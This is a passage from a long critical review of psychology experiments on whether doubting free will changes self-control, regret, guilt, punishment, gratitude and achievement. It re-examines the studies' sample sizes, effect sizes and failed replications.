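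There was still no clear effect on any of the measures. For the congruency effect and backward inhibition, the data were at least 11 times more likely if the message had no effect than if it had one. The evidence against an effect on competitor rule suppression is weaker. Competitor rule suppression was 35 milliseconds among people who had argued for free will and about 21 among those who had argued against it, as we would expect if doubt weakened control. (The paper prints the second figure as 2.94, but the average for the whole sample implies 20.94.) The difference is only 0.16 standard deviations, and the data were less than three times more likely if there was no effect. A sample of 204 people is too small to settle whether an effect of that size exists.

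The researchers excluded many more people than they kept, often because computers or internet connections had made the timing unreliable. When they included all of the nearly 600 people, the results were essentially the same.

This tests the effect of losing the belief better than most of the cheating studies do, because the two groups' beliefs actually differed. Katzir and Genschow acknowledge that the message may have changed something else that cancelled out its effect on control. They also cite recent evidence that success or failure at self-control may change how strongly people believe in free will, rather than the other way around.

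### Following others and taking risks

Someone who thinks her choices are not really hers might have less self-control, and may also see less reason to make her own decisions rather than follow other people.

Genschow and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Jessica Alquist, Sarah Ainsworth and Roy Baumeister reported in 2013 that people conformed more after an anti-free-will message, and Schrag and colleagues reported in 2016 that people took fewer risks after such a message. Genschow's group also calculated a pooled estimate of the effect on conformity.

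Baumeister's explanation fits the first finding well, since forming an opinion and defending it against a group takes effort. Lynn's heat experiment gives it slight support. People who had read the statements against free will reported a stronger urge to press the button when they had to follow the shape than when they could choose (4.8 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 8), while the others reported a weaker urge when they had to follow it (4.3 against 4.5). Lynn and colleagues compare this to the conformity finding, though the difference among those who had read the statements was not quite significant on its own.

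The second finding, a drop in risk-taking, is harder to explain by weaker self-control, because people who cannot control their impulses usually take more risks. It would make more sense if the message against free will made people passive, which might also make it easier for them to agree with others. Passivity would fit the slower button presses in the heat experiment, but not the more impulsive responses in the marble task.

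Conforming and avoiding risk can be sensible choices. Someone who knows little about a subject may do well to copy others, and a person can turn down a bad bet without giving up her independence. To show that doubting free will makes people less independent, researchers would need to know whether participants had stopped thinking for themselves or had thought about it and decided to follow the group.

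### Believing that willpower runs out

Frith's second example of a belief about the mind that changes behaviour initially looks stronger than the first. Psychologists had found that people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates gave up sooner on later tasks. The usual explanation, known as ego depletion, was that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower, which resisting the chocolates had used up.

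In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton found that people gave up sooner after an effort only if they thought of willpower as limited. They also found that people who had been led to think that effort uses up willpower persisted less after exerting themselves than people who had been led to think that practice strengthens it.

Their later work seemed to strengthen the case. Job et al. (2013), in *Beliefs about willpower determine the impact of glucose on self-control*, found that a sugary drink improved self-control only in people who thought willpower was limited. Those who thought it was plentiful did well with or without sugar. But for people who thought it was limited, believing they had consumed sugar did not have the same effect as consuming it.

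Ego depletion, the effect that Job and her colleagues set out to explain, has since become doubtful. In 2021 Vohs, who also worked on the cheating experiments, published a preregistered test in 36 laboratories that found almost no effect on average. This does not directly refute Job's theory, because participants who believed that willpower is limited might have become tired while others did not. But then the average should still show some depletion, unless few people hold the belief or the effect is small even in those who do. To test this explanation, researchers would need to have measured participants' beliefs beforehand, as with Frith's cynics and optimists.

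Even if Job's findings are correct, we may learn little from them about free will. People told that effort uses up willpower can infer how they are likely to feel during the next task, but the claim that free will is an illusion doesn't imply anything about whether they will soon be tired or should keep trying. Lynn and colleagues suggest that belief in free will affects whether people want to control themselves, while beliefs about willpower affect whether they think they can. Beliefs about willpower are much closer to self-efficacy, so they might better predict what people do.

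### Do these tasks measure self-control?

By self-control, people usually mean resisting something they want now for a reason that matters to them, as when they keep their temper, save money or don't have another cigarette. Most participants in these experiments were pressing keys in response to coloured shapes and had no particular wish to press the wrong key.

These tasks do measure something relevant, since Katzir and Genschow note that task-switching measures differ between people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and change with old age and mindfulness training. But someone might switch quickly between colours and shapes and still be unable to stick to a budget. The brain recordings are even further from everyday life. *Free Will and Neuroscience* similarly argues that what researchers measure in the brain in Libet's experiments does not match the idea of free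 will we use when we ask whether a violent person could have acted differently.

The heat experiment came closest to a real temptation, but more than half of the participants felt no need to resist it. In *The Effects of Free Will Beliefs in Japan*, Watanabe, Sakurai and Karasawa (2019) asked about the more familiar case of a decision made on impulse. Japanese students whose belief in free will had been challenged said they were less likely to override the decision, and saw overriding it as less desirable. Overriding an impulsive decision is self-control in the ordinary sense, but the students only reported what they would do, so a demand effect is possible here too.

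Doubting free will may therefore weaken self-control in ways that tasks measuring reaction times and brain waves cannot detect, especially over weeks or months. Researchers might test this better by having smokers who want to quit, or people trying to save money, read about free will several times and then tracking what they do. But if the existing measures are too remote from ordinary self-control for the failures to count against the original claim, the early successes with those measures cannot support it either.

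## Does the belief change how people see themselves and learn from their mistakes?

Slowing down after pressing the wrong key is a small way of learning from a mistake. People also think back over more serious mistakes, such as breaking a promise, and wish they had acted differently, which seems to assume that they could have. If a message against free will weakened this assumption, people might learn less from their mistakes, or they might avoid some needless misery.

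### Regret

In *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argue that the experience of acting combines a feeling of being the one who acts with a belief that one could do something else instead. Regret depends on that belief, since people can only regret an act if they think they had another option.

Frith and Metzinger describe regret as a way of punishing oneself. Groups punish people who harm others and think less of them afterwards, and a person who feels regret does both to herself. She can't shrug off the pain as she might a neighbour's disapproval, because it is her own. Frith and Metzinger think regret made people much more willing to consider the interests of their group.

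The pain of regret comes too late to change the act that caused it, but people can anticipate it before they act again. *Be warned* (Frith and Frith, 2023) describes an experiment in which children aged six and seven could wait a short time for two sweets or a longer time for four. The experimenters showed the children who chose the short wait what they had missed, and asked whether they regretted their choice. The next day these children got the same choice again, and only those who had said they felt regret waited longer.

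Adults also seem to take future regret into account. In auction experiments, people bid more when they knew they would learn the winning bid. According to the Friths, these bidders expected to feel bad if they found out they had lost by a small margin.

The auction result is good evidence that expecting regret changes choices. The result with the children is weaker evidence, because those who said they felt regret may have understood the offer better. Neither experiment changed anyone's belief in free will. Frith and Metzinger cite the early experiments on cheating, helping and slowing down after errors to show that this belief affects behaviour, but those experiments did not measure regret and have mostly held up badly.

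### Reviewing a bad decision

Suppose Ruth promises to help a friend move house, but stays in bed that morning because she is tired. Her friend carries a wardrobe downstairs alone and hurts his back.

If Ruth believes in free will, she may think she could have got up but chose not to. She feels terrible, imagines how the morning would have gone if she had been there, and decides to set an alarm when she makes a promise. The next time she wants to stay in bed, she remembers how she felt and gets up.

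If Ruth thinks free will is an illusion, her reaction depends on what she takes this to mean. If she is a fatalist, she would think her friend was going to get hurt whatever she did, so she has nothing to learn. If she is a determinist, she could think she was bound to stay in bed because she was so tired. But she can still see that her friend would have been fine if she had got up, and that an alarm would have woken her, so she knows to set one next time.

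In the Friths' view, people feel regret when they realise that a different choice would have turned out better. Frith and Metzinger argue that regret involves more, because people who feel it picture themselves as having been able to choose differently even if the past had been exactly the same. Determinism rules out that ability. They accept that this picture may be false, and suggest that regret may be a form of self-deception that helps groups hold together.

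The determinist Ruth may therefore learn the same lesson but feel less pain. We need experiments to find out whether people still act on such lessons when the pain is weaker.

### Learning from guilt

In *Guilty, free, and wise* (2010), Tyler Stillman and Roy Baumeister report three studies in which people led to doubt free will learned less from emotional experiences.

*Determinism, Alief, and Observer-Dependent Freedom* (Scherbart, 2013), a philosophy dissertation, describes the first two studies. In the first, people read one of the usual three sets of 15 statements. They then wrote about a time they had hurt someone, noting the person's initials so that they would have a real event in mind, and rated how much they had learned from it, from 1 (nothing at all) to 7 (a great deal). The average was 6.60 after the neutral statements and 3.83 after the statements against free will, a difference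 of 1.45 standard deviations.

An effect that large is hard to believe when such messages usually change belief in free will by only about 0.29. The *p*-value that Scherbart reports, 0.048, also suggests that very few people took part. With 20 people in each group, a difference this big would give a *p* far below 0.001. The figures do fit a group of five who read the neutral statements and a group of six who read the statements against free will. Using the standard deviations Scherbart gives (0.89 and 2.56):

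- Pooled standard deviation = √((4 × 0.89² + 5 × 2.56²)/9) ≈ 2.00
- Standard error = 2.00 × √(1/5 + 1/6) ≈ 1.21
- *t* = (6.60 − 3.83)/1.21 ≈ 2.29, which gives *p* = 0.048

The averages also fit groups of five and six people, since 6.60 is 33 divided by 5 and 3.83 is 23 divided by 6. With groups this small, only a very large difference, about 1.4 standard deviations or more, could have been statistically significant.

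In the second study, people wrote an essay about what they had learned from hurting someone, and four research assistants rated it. They rated the lessons of people who had read statements against free will as less valuable (16.4 out of 28, against 23.4 for the neutral group) and less likely to benefit them in the long run. But they did not rate these people as significantly less intent on changing their behaviour, which is what matters most to anyone they might hurt next. Scherbart says that the averages come from only some of the participants, and the figures are again consistent with about five people in each group.

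Another problem with both studies is that the participants had hurt someone before they came to the laboratory, perhaps years earlier, so 15 statements could not change what they had learned at the time. At most, the statements changed how people now interpreted or described the event. Scherbart also mentions no check that the statements had changed anyone's belief in free will.

In the third study, Stillman and Baumeister avoided the problem of old memories by making people feel guilty about harming the environment and then recording whether they joined a campus recycling programme. Those who had been led to doubt free will were less likely to join. This is a better measure of learning because the guilt was fresh and joining takes some effort. But joining is also a way of helping, so the message could have made people less helpful, as in other studies, without affecting what they learned.

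In the second and third studies, people who scored low on psychopathy also learned more. This fits the idea that people learn from guilt because it hurts, since people who score high tend to feel less guilt.

### Imagining what might have been

Ruth has to imagine getting out of bed before she can wish she had. Psychologists call thoughts about how things might have gone counterfactual thinking. In *The making of might-have-beens*, Alquist, Ainsworth and colleagues (2015) argue that these thoughts assume one situation can have several possible outcomes. Most theories of free will share this assumption and determinism contradicts it, so the team predicted that people who believe in free will would have more counterfactual thoughts.

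They tested this in three studies and found the pattern they had predicted. In the first two, they used messages to change people's belief in free will. Seto and Hicks (2016), in *Disassociating the Agent From the Self*, describe the extra thoughts as being about the self and suggest that these thoughts help people see how they could act better in future.

However, thinking more about what might have been does not necessarily mean learning more. Someone who lies awake replaying an argument may learn nothing after the first ten minutes. Such thoughts also do not require a belief in free will. People have them about events nobody chose, as when they say a picnic would have gone well if it hadn't rained. A message against free will may discourage people from thinking about their own choices in this way, but determinism does not give them a reason to stop.

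### Feeling like oneself

Belief in free will might affect how people see themselves in general, as well as how much they regret particular acts. The psychologists Seto and Hicks reasoned that people see their power to choose as central to who they are, so those who came to doubt it might feel out of touch with their "true self", the person they think they are deep down.

Seto and Hicks doubted that reading abstract statements would engage people, so they invented a more personal method. Participants first read a paragraph reporting that research had traced most behaviour either to personal choices or to outside influences. They then picked a few statements about free will from a list of ten and described events from their own lives that showed the statements to be true or false. In an article for The Conversation, Seto says that people in the high-belief group described experiences such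 as changing careers or resisting drugs, while those in the low-belief group described experiences such as growing up in poverty or having a domineering boss.

Seto and Hicks ran a pilot study with 145 students, then two online studies with final samples of 297 and 282 Americans. In the second online study, which they preregistered, people also made 24 imaginary choices between money for themselves and money for charity, then rated how well the choices expressed their true selves. All the ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

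| Study | Measure | Low-belief group | High-belief group | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief in free will | 3.81 | 5.60 | 1.18 |
| 1 | Feeling out of touch with oneself | 2.59 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Awareness of one's true self | 5.09 | 5.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Belief in free will | 4.06 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| 2 | Feeling out of touch with oneself right now | 2.32 | 2.04 | 0.19 (not significant) |
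| 2 | Feeling that one's choices were authentic | 4.72 | 5.23 | 0.35 |

In both of Seto and Hicks's studies, the manipulation changed people's belief in free will, and the gap in belief between the groups was about four times the average in Genschow's meta-analysis. The effects on how people saw themselves were much smaller, and even the low-belief group did not feel very estranged from themselves. The samples were far larger than in Stillman and Baumeister's first two studies, so these results deserve more trust. Seto and Hicks also report running two more replications.

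It is less clear that belief in free will caused the differences. A woman who has just described working for a bully has good reason to feel less like herself, whatever she thinks about free will. The method may have worked by reminding people of times when they were poor or powerless. If so, the differences reflect the effects of remembering being constrained, which is closer to locus of control than to belief in free will.

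The check on belief does not settle this, because people rated only one statement ("People have complete free will"), right after writing for several minutes for or against that idea. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be a demand effect. The study also had no neutral group, so the high-belief essays may have made people feel better rather than the low-belief essays making them feel worse. Seto and Hicks acknowledge this possibility, but suspect from earlier experiments that lowering the belief matters more.

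Suppose the change in belief did cause these differences, and the two always move in the proportion found in Study 1. An ordinary message that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then change people's sense of knowing themselves by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers would need well over 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small.

Seto has since used the same method to study other parts of people's self-image. Seto (2026), in *Belief in Free Will: An Existential Psychological Dynamic*, reports that people who wrote about low free will felt they had less time left to achieve their goals and less chance of rising in society. The second result shows the method's weakness particularly well, because people who have just written about growing up poor may well think it is hard to get rich.

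Seto also suggests that her findings help explain the cheating experiments, since people who lose touch with their true selves may stop controlling their behavior. But her studies did not show that people who felt less authentic behaved worse, and the larger replications of the cheating experiments found no increase in cheating.

### Meaning in life

Some people fear that if nobody has free will, their achievements and relationships mean less. In four studies, reported in *Subjective correlates and consequences of belief in free will*, Crescioni, Baumeister and colleagues (2016) measured or changed people's belief in free will. To change it, they had people rewrite statements about free will in their own words, a method that Seto and Hicks say works. According to Seto, people who had been led to doubt free will rated their lives as less meaningful, and people whose belief had been strengthened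 set themselves more meaningful goals.

Andrew Moynihan, Eric Igou and Wijnand van Tilburg argued in *Free, connected, and meaningful* (2017) that belief in free will makes people feel that they belong with others, and that this makes life feel more meaningful.

The effect could also come from the tone of the messages. Statements that call people biological computers are bleak, and any bleak text might make life seem pointless. In their experiments on conformity, Alquist, Ainsworth and Baumeister controlled for this by giving one group equally gloomy statements on another subject, such as one comparing the world to a colony of ants that repeat their behaviour until they die. The statements against free will still increased conformity more than the gloomy ones did. Studies of meaning in life need the same comparison, because a bleak message is even more likely to affect people's answers about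 whether life has a point.

*The Life Of A Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful And Satisfactory* defends a plausible view, since a sceptic can love her children and enjoy her work without thinking that she deserves credit for either. People who have doubted free will for years have had time to work this out, unlike volunteers who have just met the idea in an experiment. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much meaning people lose when they give up the belief.

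Genschow's group had too few studies to calculate pooled effects for learning from guilt, counterfactual thinking, authenticity or meaning in life. Seto's 2026 review discusses the failed replications of the cheating result but cites no attempt by another team to repeat the findings on these four subjects. We therefore know much less about these subjects than about cheating, where the first results also looked convincing before replications failed.

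### Relief from self-blame

Doubting free will might also do people good, since regret and guilt can do harm. Frith and Metzinger cite research linking regret to anxiety, depression and going over the same thoughts again and again. They also cite an experiment in which people took longer to fall asleep after researchers made them feel regret. Even if Frith and Metzinger are right that regret helps the group, it can harm the person who feels it.

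Whether someone benefits from feeling less bad about a mistake may depend on whether she blames what she did or herself as a whole. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* calls the first feeling guilt and the second shame. Guilt can be useful feedback, while shame tends to be overwhelming and gives a person little idea of what to change. After letting a friend down, someone who feels guilty thinks that she did something wrong, while someone who feels ashamed thinks that she is a selfish person.

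Doubting free will could reduce Ruth's shame by leading her to think she did not choose her character. It could also make her shame worse. If she reads that genes determine who people are, she may decide that she is selfish by nature and will never change. To find out, researchers would have to measure guilt and shame separately, but the studies by Stillman and Baumeister that Scherbart describes asked only about guilt.

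There is little direct evidence that doubting free will makes people more forgiving of themselves. The University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs* describes a laboratory experiment with 260 participants to test this. Participants write about a time they regret hurting someone, then read arguments either for determinism or for free will. The researchers predict that those who read about determinism will forgive themselves more.

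Stillman and Baumeister's first study used the same writing task, but people read the statements first. Both predictions could be correct, since people who read that free will is an illusion might forgive themselves more and also learn less. Whether the message helped them would then depend on how harshly they had been treating themselves. Someone who has tormented herself for ten years over a careless remark has probably learned all she can from it, while someone who hurt a friend yesterday may forgive herself before she has apologised. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by asking people how they feel at the end of a session. They would need to follow people for weeks or months to find out whether they made amends and whether they did the same thing again.

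## Does the belief change how people blame, punish and thank others?

Someone who forgives herself because she thinks nobody acts freely has the same reason to forgive other people, and may have less reason to thank them. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly by asking volunteers to sentence imaginary criminals or to say how grateful they feel for a favour.

### Two reasons to punish

Suppose a man has beaten someone to death. One reason to imprison him is that he deserves to suffer for what he did, a view called retributivism. Another is that prison may stop him from killing again, discourage others or help him reform. This second view, consequentialism, holds that the right punishment is the one with the best results, whether or not he deserves it.

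Doubting free will should weaken only the first reason. If the man could not have done otherwise, it is harder to say that he deserves to suffer, but locking him up still protects his neighbours. Shariff and Vohs (2014) compare this attitude to how people deal with viruses and floods, from which they want protection but not revenge.

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction in four studies. In the first, 244 Americans answered the free will items of the FAD-Plus, read descriptions of the two views, and rated how important each should be in punishing criminals. Those who believed more strongly in free will gave more weight to retribution (a correlation of 0.24) but not to good results (−0.02). The link with retribution fell to 0.16 once the researchers accounted for age, gender, education, religion and politics. Social conservatism predicted support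 for retribution about twice as well as belief in free will did.

### The offender who is already cured

In the second study, 46 students read one of the two pages by Crick and then, supposedly for an unrelated experiment, imagined they were jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. To leave retribution as the only reason for prison, the researchers told them that the man would first have two years of treatment that almost always works, and that the lawyers on both sides agreed that holding him longer would not deter anyone else.

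The students chose one of seven sentences, from no prison (1) to life without parole (7). Those who had read that free will is an illusion averaged 2.91, or roughly five years, and the others averaged 3.96, or roughly ten. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, nearly three times the usual effect of such messages on belief in free will itself.

In the third study, 88 students read magazine-style articles that never mentioned free will. Half read about brain-imaging research suggesting that people's actions do not begin with their conscious intentions, and half read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain research chose shorter sentences (3.10 against 3.83, *d* = 0.45) and blamed the man less (5.48 against 6.03 out of 7). The difference in blame could statistically account for the difference in sentences. But the students judged both at about the same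 time, so some may have chosen a sentence first and then reported a matching amount of blame.

The last study followed students through a ten-week course. Those taking introductory neuroscience significantly reduced their recommended sentence, from 3.41 to 2.91, while those taking geography went from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not significant. But Shariff and colleagues found no significant difference between the two changes (*p* = 0.64). They also did not ask the students about free will, so we don't know whether the course affected that belief. The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain did become more lenient, but their grades did not predict this change.

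The paper therefore contains two small successful experiments and a course that may have had no effect. Shariff and colleagues report further replication attempts only in an online supplement. These figures come from the version published in June 2014, for which the journal later issued a corrigendum.

### Asking judges

Shariff and colleagues suggested that neuroscience might make judges and jurors more lenient. In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues tested this on 87 judges in Germany. Heinz Hawickhorst, a judge on the research team, recruited the participants and helped write ten realistic criminal cases, including a contract killing and a fatal car accident. Each judge read one of Crick's two pages, then recommended a prison sentence for each case.

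Judges who had read the page against free will recommended 110 months on average, and the others 115. The difference was not significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The difference was about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error from roughly −0.3 to 0.55, a range that includes an effect as large as the one in Shariff's third study. The data were only 2.6 times more likely if the page made no difference than if it made one, which statisticians regard as weak evidence of no effect.

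Genschow and colleagues report that the page weakened the judges' belief in free will (4.48 against 4.86 out of 7). But this score is an average of the Free Will Inventory's items on free will, dualism and the rejection of determinism. They give the parts separately in a footnote, and most of the change was in dualism (3.93 against 4.67). On the items about free will, the two groups scored almost the same (3.89 and 3.98). We can therefore learn little from the study about how judges would sentence if they stopped believing in free will.

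The team's explanation is that following rules and earlier sentences protects judges from passing influences. That may be true of experienced criminal judges, but these judges averaged 16 years in private law and less than three in criminal law. A simpler possibility is that the cases, unlike Shariff's, left the judges free to punish in order to prevent crime, so even a judge who no longer believed that offenders deserve punishment could have given the same sentence. The judges' ratings do not support this, because those who had read the page against free will said they had focused more on retribution than on deterrence, the opposite of what Shariff's team would expect.

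Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges gave an imaginary psychopath a shorter sentence if the description included a biological cause of his condition. That information was about one offender, whereas Crick's page is about everybody. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) think this is the important difference. In their experiments, weakening people's general belief in free will did not change how much they blamed or punished wrongdoers, but people's judgements of whether a particular person had a choice did affect blame.

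### Character and circumstance

People often explain what others do by their character when the situation would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. In one study in Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017), *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, 210 people read an essay for or against prayer in schools. They knew the student who wrote it had been told which side to take, yet they still rated the student as much more in favour of school prayer when the essay supported it (5.97 out of 7) than when it opposed it (1.88).

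In the essay study, people who believed more strongly in free will had a slightly stronger bias (a correlation of 0.18). The correlation was about 0.35 in a preregistered study in which 469 people explained the behaviour of characters in short stories. The researchers had thought the belief might increase the bias, because people who see their own actions as their own doing may see other people's actions the same way. They had also thought it might reduce the bias, because correcting a first impression takes effort and the belief may strengthen self-control, as Baumeister thinks.

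In two experiments the team also tried to change people's belief in free will by having them read Crick's page. The bias fell by 0.41 standard deviations among 164 people, and by 0.19 in a preregistered replication with 504. The second result is some of the better evidence that an anti-free-will message affects anything beyond the belief itself, although it was only just significant (*p* = 0.036). People who read the page gave more weight to the situation in the first experiment and slightly less weight to character in the second.

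It is less certain that the change in belief was responsible. In the larger experiment, belief fell by 0.22 standard deviations, and its correlation with the bias was 0.26. If that correlation was causal, the fall in belief should have reduced the bias by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.26). The margin of error for the measured reduction includes 0.06, but Crick's page may also have affected the bias more directly. A reader who has just learned that behaviour comes from nerve cells might look for outside causes without first changing her mind about free will.

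In the team's last study, of 212 people, those who believed more strongly in free will wanted more punishment for bad behaviour (a correlation of 0.27) and more reward for good behaviour (0.32), partly because they attributed more of that behaviour to character. In *The hand of God or the hand of Maradona*, Genschow, Rigoni and Brass found that stronger believers in free will were also slightly more inclined to think that footballers who handled the ball had meant to.

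Genschow and Vehlow (2021), in *Free to blame*, found in three studies that people with a stronger belief in free will also blame victims more for their misfortunes. Such a person might ask, for example, why a woman who was robbed had walked home alone. In the third study, the link remained after the researchers accounted for religion, politics and the belief that the world is fair, which can lead people to think victims deserve their bad luck.

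Like these studies of victims, *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) did not try to change anyone's belief. It used survey data from 46 countries. People who believed more strongly in free will were more likely to favour harsh punishment of criminals. In countries with little corruption, but not in corrupt ones, they were also less tolerant of unethical behaviour. Martin and colleagues say that this confirms the causal conclusions of the experiments, but a survey cannot do that.

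### Saying thank you

Earlier research suggests that people feel more grateful for a favour when it required more of the giver, when it was worth more to the recipient, and when the giver sincerely wanted to help. From this, MacKenzie, Vohs and Baumeister (2014) reasoned in *You Didn't Have to Do That* that doubting free will would make people less grateful, because a favour that someone was bound to do seems less sincere.

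In questionnaires given to two small online samples, people with a stronger belief in free will described themselves as more grateful in general (correlations of 0.22 and 0.39). In the first of three experiments that followed, students rewrote statements about free will, then described events for which they were grateful to someone. In the second, they read an essay for or against free will and were told to write two pages without using the letters A or N, until an experimenter kindly excused them. In the third, people imagined that they were short of change in a shop and a stranger gave them the rest.

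| Reason for gratitude | People | Scale | After anti-free-will message | After pro-free-will message | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event in their own lives | 50 | 1 to 11 | 7.12 | 8.94 | 0.75 |
| Being let off the task | 42 | 1 to 9 | 5.95 | 7.36 | 0.64 |
| An imagined stranger's help | 64 | 0 to 100 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 0.57 |

The first experiment also had a neutral group, which was as grateful as the group that rewrote statements in favour of free will (both 8.94), so the anti-free-will statements seem to have lowered gratitude. But each student described three events, and the table gives only the first. The difference was not significant for the second event and was gone by the third. MacKenzie and colleagues think the effect of the statements was wearing off, which is possible, since belief in free will also seems to recover during a session.

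In the other two experiments, people who had read the essay against free will also thought the helper had been less sincere, which fits the team's explanation. But determinism doesn't imply that helpers are less sincere. A stranger whose kindness was the inevitable result of her upbringing still wanted to help, and many of us are most grateful to friends who would never have considered refusing. The readers may have taken the essay to mean that people act like machines and don't really want anything.

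The *p*-values for the three comparisons in the table are 0.03, 0.045 and 0.027, all just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true effects were exactly as large as those reported, each experiment would have reached significance only a little more than half the time, and all three would have done so about one time in five. The team might have been lucky, or there may have been other studies or analyses that did not find the effect. MacKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, but are reassured that they found the same pattern several times.

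### Wanting someone to have been free

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) argue in *Free to punish* that the desire to punish often comes first and leads people to believe that the wrongdoer acted freely. This reverses the order assumed so far, in which people first decide whether someone acted freely and then decide how much to blame him. For example, a father who learns that a drunk driver has injured his daughter wants the driver punished and doesn't want to hear about the driver's difficult childhood. He believes the driver had a choice because he needs that to be true in order to blame him.

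Miessler's blog post *Just World Theory, Free Will, and Apathy* (2015) summarises the team's five studies. People reported a stronger belief in free will after thinking about an immoral act than a neutral one, and a stronger wish to punish seemed to explain the difference. Students believed in free will more when they thought there was a cheater in their class. People were also less persuaded by arguments against free will after reading about real wrongdoing. Clark's doctoral thesis, *A motivated account of free will belief*, reports ten studies and adds that people thought history's villains had more freedom of choice than its heroes.

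Monroe and Ysidron (2019) repeated some of this work in three experiments, two of which used the original methods exactly. They confirmed that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves badly than to someone who does something neutral, but did not find that bad behaviour strengthens people's belief in free will in general.

They also doubted that the wish to punish explained even the first result. In a further experiment they tested the idea that unusual acts, whether good, bad or merely strange, look freer than normal ones. We learn little about a man from the suit he wears to an office where nearly everybody wears one, but if he wears a wedding dress, we assume that it was his own idea, even if we have no wish to punish him.

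Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019) replied in *Motivated free will belief* with 14 new studies, seven of them preregistered, of 4,014 people in total. In eight of the studies, participants rated the bad behaviour as no more abnormal, and sometimes less abnormal, than the behaviour it was compared with. They still saw more free will in the bad behaviour, so abnormality cannot be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, since strange but harmless acts may look free for a different reason than crimes do.

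The published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), also pools earlier results. The average correlation is 0.25 for judgements of a particular person's freedom and 0.13 for belief in free will in general. If the groups were of equal size, these correspond to differences of about 0.52 and 0.26 standard deviations. Anti-free-will messages usually lower the general belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so thinking about a crime may raise it nearly as much as those messages reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence does not settle the matter, and Monroe and Ysidron could not reproduce the weaker result, on general belief.

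If Clark's group is even partly right, the surveys become much harder to interpret. Punitive people may believe in free will because it justifies the punishments they already favour, and people who blame victims may do so to justify that blame. This would explain why the belief is linked to support for retribution but not for prevention, since only retribution needs this justification.

The experiments are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned what to read. But researchers often measured belief in free will after participants had judged the offender, as they did with the German judges and in Shariff's third study. If thinking about a killing strengthens the belief, judging ten violent cases may have restored whatever belief the judges had lost from reading Crick. Or students who had chosen a harsh sentence may have reported a stronger belief to fit it, so the measure meant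 to show whether the reading had changed their belief would partly reflect the sentence they chose. Shariff's team reduced this problem by also testing the articles on separate volunteers who had not judged anyone, and belief was lower there too.

The two effects could also reinforce each other. For example, an angry juror might decide that the accused was free and then feel justified in wanting a harsher sentence. To separate the effects, researchers could measure belief in free will before and after the crime story, and vary both the message and how strongly the offender makes people want to punish him. They would need to ask about the offender's freedom separately from everyone else's, because the effects in both Monroe's and Clark's experiments were clearest when people judged one particular person.

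## Do people with a stronger belief in free will live differently?

Most experiments so far changed people's beliefs only a little, and probably not for long. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) reports that a text had no effect over time when participants did not connect the questions about free will with the earlier session in which they had read it. People who have doubted free will for years may live differently from volunteers who have doubted it for a few minutes, but a single laboratory session cannot show whether they do.

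Surveys can show whether people with a stronger belief in free will live differently. Researchers ask people what they already believe, then look at how they work, study and feel. If the belief makes people try slightly harder every day, the difference might show up in their grades or health after a year. But strong believers may differ from doubters in other ways, so something other than the belief could explain the difference.

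### Work

Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues (2010), in *Personal Philosophy and Personnel Achievement*, studied 65 people at a day-labour agency, who filled in questionnaires while they waited for work. A supervisor then rated their effort, reliability, attendance, influence on other workers and work in general. Workers who believed more strongly in free will tended to get better ratings overall (a correlation of 0.30). Their energy, satisfaction with life and belief in the value of hard work did not predict the ratings.

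With 65 people, the margin of error puts the correlation between about 0.06 and 0.51, so the link could be anywhere from close to nothing to strong. The researchers also added up answers to the whole questionnaire, not just the items about free will, so some workers may have scored high mainly because they rejected fate.

In the same paper, 143 students said how well they expected to do in their careers. Those who believed more strongly in free will expected to do better (0.33), though conscientiousness was a better predictor (0.43). Belief in free will explained another 5% of the differences in students' expectations after the researchers accounted for personality, admissions test scores and locus of control.

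Stillman and colleagues conclude that belief in free will predicts job performance even after accounting for conscientiousness and locus of control. But they measured those two traits only in the students, who were predicting their own success. We don't know whether the belief would still predict supervisors' ratings of the labourers after accounting for how conscientious the labourers were.

Marginal Revolution's *The culture that is Bryan Caplan* (2010), a blog post about Stillman and colleagues' study, suggests that people who have private reasons to expect success may believe in free will because they want the credit. Believing that the future is fixed does not always make people idle. Stillman and colleagues mention the Calvinists, who thought God had already decided who would be saved and worked hard to convince themselves that they were among the chosen.

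A more recent study, *Examining the Relationship Between Free Will Belief and Job Crafting in Nurses* (2025), looked at job crafting, which means reshaping one's own tasks and working relationships. Of the 435 nurses in the study, 77% chose a description of a universe with free will over a deterministic one. This group reported about 0.32 standard deviations more job crafting than the rest.

### Grades

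Feldman, Chandrashekar and Wong (2016), in *The Freedom to Excel*, gave 116 students in Hong Kong a spelling test. Students with a stronger belief in free will found more of the mistakes (a correlation of 0.20) and found them faster. The team then measured belief in free will among 614 students at the start of a semester and collected their grades at the end. Belief in free will had a correlation of 0.08 with the grade in one course and 0.09 with the average across all courses, which the team had for 518 of the students.

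Both correlations are only just statistically significant, and the belief accounts for less than 1% of the differences in grades. A student whose belief was one standard deviation stronger than another's would have a grade average about 0.05 points higher, on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

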